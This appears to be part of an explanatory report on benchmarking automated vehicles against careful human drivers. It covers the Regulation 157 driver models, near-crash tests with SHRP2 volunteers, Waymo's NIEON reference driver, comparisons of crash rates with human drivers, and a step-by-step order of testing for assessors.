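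Performance model 1 simulates a driver who reacts after a fixed delay. The driver treats a car in the next lane as wandering normally until the car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and takes 0.6 seconds to reach the full deceleration of 7.6 m/s².

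The delay adds up to 1.15 seconds, however fast the other car is moving sideways. A car drifting at 0.5 metres per second moves another 0.6 metres in that time, while one cutting in at 1.5 metres per second moves 1.7 metres.

Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, both cars are 1.8 metres wide, and the car behind is in the middle of its lane. The other car enters the path of the car behind after moving 1.7 metres sideways, which is 1.325 metres beyond the point where the model detects the movement. The slowly drifting car takes 2.65 seconds to cover that distance, so the model starts braking 1.5 seconds before the paths overlap. The fast one takes 0.88 seconds, so the model starts braking about a quarter of a second too late, when the other car is already 0.4 metres into its path.

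Performance model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes gently at first. It first checks whether another car is ahead, slower and moving towards the model's lane. It then compares how long the other car would take to reach the model's path with how long the model's car would take to pass the other car completely. If the other car would arrive before the model's car has passed, or no more than 0.1 seconds after, there is a potential conflict.

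How hard the model then brakes depends on the gap *g*. With its own speed *v* and the other car's speed *u*, in metres per second, the regulation's values give two distances in metres:

*S* = 0.75*v* + *v*²/8 − *u*²/14 + 4

*U* = 0.75*v* + *v*²/12 − *u*²/14 + 2

Like the safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, these compare how far each car travels before it stops. The model does not brake if the gap is longer than *S*. Between *S* and *U*, its braking in m/s² is

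4(*S* − *g*)/(*S* − *U*)

The braking rises steadily from zero to 4 m/s², which the regulation treats as comfortable. If a collision is imminent, a separate calculation raises it to as much as 6 m/s².

For example, a car might be travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with another car 72 metres ahead in the next lane travelling at 25 metres per second. *S* is then about 94 metres and *U* about 55 metres, so the model brakes at 2.3 m/s² if the other car starts to move into the first car's lane. The fixed-delay model would not brake until the gap had shrunk to 10 metres, when the time to collision reaches 2 seconds.

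The same example shows a weakness in the Fuzzy Safety Model. If both cars are 5 metres long, the faster one needs 16.4 seconds to close the gap and pass. With 1.7 metres between their sides, a sideways drift of just over 10 centimetres per second is enough for the model to count a conflict, though drivers often drift that fast without leaving their lane.

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the Fuzzy Safety Model and compared it with three others, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). They found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of scenarios that counted as unpreventable, so a benchmark that includes it is stricter. They also found that their model was the best of the four at classifying real traffic. But they were assessing their own model, and they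 used everyday motorway driving, which contains few emergencies.

### How the models compare with real drivers

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes involving SHRP2 volunteers. In each one, another vehicle had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. They reconstructed the movements of both vehicles from video, then removed the volunteer's braking, so the car kept a constant speed until the driver model took over. The other vehicle repeated its recorded movements.

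| | Volunteers | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the volunteer | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked before the other vehicle reached the lane line | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-delay model braked later than the volunteer in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. It did not brake in the other four events, and none of them ended in a crash. In all three of the model's crashes, the other vehicle was moving sideways relatively fast, as in the calculation above.

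The fixed-delay model crashed in 3 of the 38 events, but only 24 of them tested whether a model can avoid a crash. In the other 14, even a simulated driver who never reacted did not crash. The relevant crash rate is therefore 3 in 24, or 13%, which is higher than the full set of events suggests. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 32%.

Olleja and colleagues conclude that the fixed-delay model does not represent a competent and careful driver in near-crashes, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model seems overly careful. They argue that both lack a measure of urgency, such as how fast the other vehicle is moving sideways or how soon it will enter the path. People respond to urgency, so they react sooner to an abrupt lane change than to a slow one.

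Either error affects what a regulator approves. If an automated car crashed in one of the three events, the fixed-delay model would classify the crash as unpreventable, even though a volunteer avoided crashing in the same event. An overly cautious model can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a car wobbles in its lane and suddenly cuts in two seconds later. A model that brakes at the wobble may avoid a crash when no reasonable driver could, and the regulator would then hold the automated car to an impossible standard.

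The strength of the comparison depends on how good the volunteers were at driving. Of the volunteers, 66% were under 35 and 34% were under 25, compared with 32% and 13% of licensed US drivers. The hard-braking triggers also missed many of the most and least attentive drivers. The researchers excluded events with distracted drivers, which skews the sample towards safer drivers, but also events that looked harmless on video, which skews it towards riskier ones. They think the volunteers were probably average drivers or slightly worse.

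If so, a careful driver should brake earlier than the volunteers did. This strengthens the case against the fixed-delay model, but it also means that early braking alone is not a fault in the Fuzzy Safety Model. The evidence against the Fuzzy Safety Model comes from cases where it braked without a good reason. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the volunteer, and in one it reacted to a vehicle two lanes away. When its developers ran it on highD, it often braked for vehicles that never left their lane.

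Neither model can steer, so both count a crash as unpreventable if a driver could avoid it only by changing lane. The test can't show how the models compare with a careful driver when steering is needed, because the researchers had excluded the near-crashes in which the volunteer swerved.

### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), is sober, awake and already looking at the danger. NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the scene departs from what the driver expected. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström et al.) sets out this approach. The Regulation 157 models don't account for urgency in this way.

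Waymo researchers simulated reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with either NIEON or Waymo's software in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon et al., 2022) reports that NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

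The difference between NIEON and the software could be only a few crashes. If there were 16, for example, NIEON would have avoided ten and the software twelve. Waymo also built both the benchmark and the system under test. The sample has the opposite bias to the SHRP2 near-crashes, because the people in fatal crashes had failed to avoid them, while every SHRP2 volunteer had succeeded. An assessor needs near-crashes to check that the reference driver is at least as good as people who avoided a crash, and crashes to find the limits of what the reference driver can avoid.

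The UK consultation says that one operator's "ideal human driver" may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions". The result can depend on when the comparison begins. Suppose an automated car passes parked vehicles at 50 km/h and a child steps out 15 metres ahead. An attentive driver at the same speed, with a response time of one second, covers 14 metres before braking and hits the child at about 48 km/h. At 30 km/h, the same driver stops in less than 13 metres. If the reference driver takes over at the car's own speed, the crash looks unpreventable, even though a careful driver would have been going more slowly. To test care as well as competence in an emergency, the assessor has to let the reference driver choose the speed and the gap before the hazard appears.

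Hand-built models also cover only the situations that their designers had in mind. The EU-funded BERTHA project has developed driver models from a wider range of behaviour and released them in an open repository, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026). These models represent how much drivers differ, which is useful for simulating traffic, but they don't identify which drivers are careful.

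A 2026 proposal for a driver foundation model would extend the learned approach. A foundation model is a large network, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks, so a single model of human driving might serve as the benchmark at junctions and crossings as well as on motorways. But a network trained on ordinary recordings would represent typical drivers rather than careful ones. Developers would have to train it on drivers known to be attentive and law-abiding, or label the recordings so that they can prompt the model to produce that kind of driving.

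Such a benchmark could also share the planner's mistakes. If both learn from the same recordings, both may fail to slow down for a hidden crossing, and the comparison would not reveal the error. Assessors would therefore need to test the benchmark on near-crashes and crashes from other sources, as Olleja and colleagues did with the models in Regulation 157. A network that predicts well on average could still brake too late in the rare events used to judge whether a crash was preventable.

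### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Simulated drivers can't show how often a vehicle will get into trouble on real roads. For that, analysts count its crashes per kilometre and compare them with a human rate. The UK consultation cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) without a human driver, up to January 2025. It reports these reductions compared with human drivers:

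| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Serious injury | 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

The consultation also cites research on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, based on data from Waymo, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Two separate kinds of record now show large differences, but both describe one company's fleet in selected US cities. The records end in January 2025, so they don't cover the software and cities that Waymo has added since.

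The human crash rate has to come from similar roads and count the same kinds of crash as the fleet's rate. At the national rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres, human drivers would have about 114 crashes in 91 million kilometres. At San Francisco's rate of one per 24,800 kilometres, which uses a broader count, they would have about 3,700. A fleet with 500 crashes over that distance would have more than four times as many as human drivers by the national rate, but about one-seventh as many by the San Francisco rate. Analysts therefore match the city, the type of road and, if possible, the time of day. Motorway driving needs a separate comparison because it involves fewer conflicts per kilometre but higher speeds.

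Under-reporting distorts the comparison further. Suppose people have ten crashes per million kilometres but report only four, while an automated fleet has eight and reports them all. The published figures make the fleet look twice as dangerous as people, although it has 20% fewer crashes. Analysts can reduce the problem by comparing only crashes that people nearly always report, such as those with a serious injury or an inflated airbag. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports, but people also settle small bumps without making a claim. According to the consultation, problems with data collection in some British police forces make local comparisons less reliable.

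Serious crashes are reported more reliably, but they are rare. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would be involved in less than one death over 56.7 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower than theirs. A British pilot with 20 cars, each driving 50,000 kilometres a year, would cover 1 million kilometres a year in total. To show that it has fewer than one crash per 800,000 kilometres, it would have to run for almost two and a half years without a crash.

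A comparison with average drivers also doesn't show by itself whether a vehicle meets the legal standard. Suppose careful and competent drivers crash half as often as the average. (Nobody has measured this, partly because crash statistics don't record who was careful.) A fleet with 20% fewer crashes than average would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it would crash 60% more often than careful ones. It would meet the UK's aim of improving road safety overall but not its standard for the vehicle. A fleet with 85% fewer crashes than average would also crash 70% less often than careful drivers.

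An overall rate can also hide a specific failure. Federal agencies investigated how Waymo's vehicles behave around school buses despite the company's low injury rates. A fleet might prevent hundreds of rear-end crashes by never getting distracted and still handle one rare situation worse than any careful driver would. The careful and competent standard also applies to single situations, so good driving elsewhere does not make up for such a failure.

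### The order in which to apply the tests

An assessor can start with the tests that need no driving on public roads and leave those that need millions of kilometres until last.

1. **Define the conditions and check the rules.** Establish on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather the vehicle may drive. Then test whether it keeps to speed limits, stops fully at stop signs and leaves the required gaps. No human benchmark can excuse a failure here.
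2. **Examine the reference driver.** Find out whose driving it is based on and how the developer excluded impaired, distracted and law-breaking drivers. Run it on near-crashes and crashes that played no part in building it, and compare when it brakes as well as whether it crashes.
3. **Simulate critical scenarios.** Run the vehicle's software and more than one reference driver in each scenario. If the reference drivers disagree about whether a crash was preventable, calculate whether braking or steering could physically have avoided it. Repeat the scenario with the reference driver choosing its own speed and gap in advance.
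4. **Confirm the results on a track and on the road.** Repeat a sample of the simulated scenarios with the real vehicle, because a simulator may assume better sensors or brakes than it has. Driving examiners can judge behaviour that the models don't cover, such as giving way at a narrow gap.
5. **Release a small fleet and monitor it.** Investigate near-crashes, traffic violations and hard braking one by one, since the fleet will have too few crashes for statistics. Add each new kind of failure to the simulated scenarios and repeat the tests after every major software update.
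6. **Compare crash rates.** Begin with frequent, minor crashes, correcting for under-reporting, and move on to serious injuries and deaths as the distance grows. Publish results separately for pedestrians, cyclists and each type of road, with the margin of error, and state whether the human rate describes average drivers or a more careful group.
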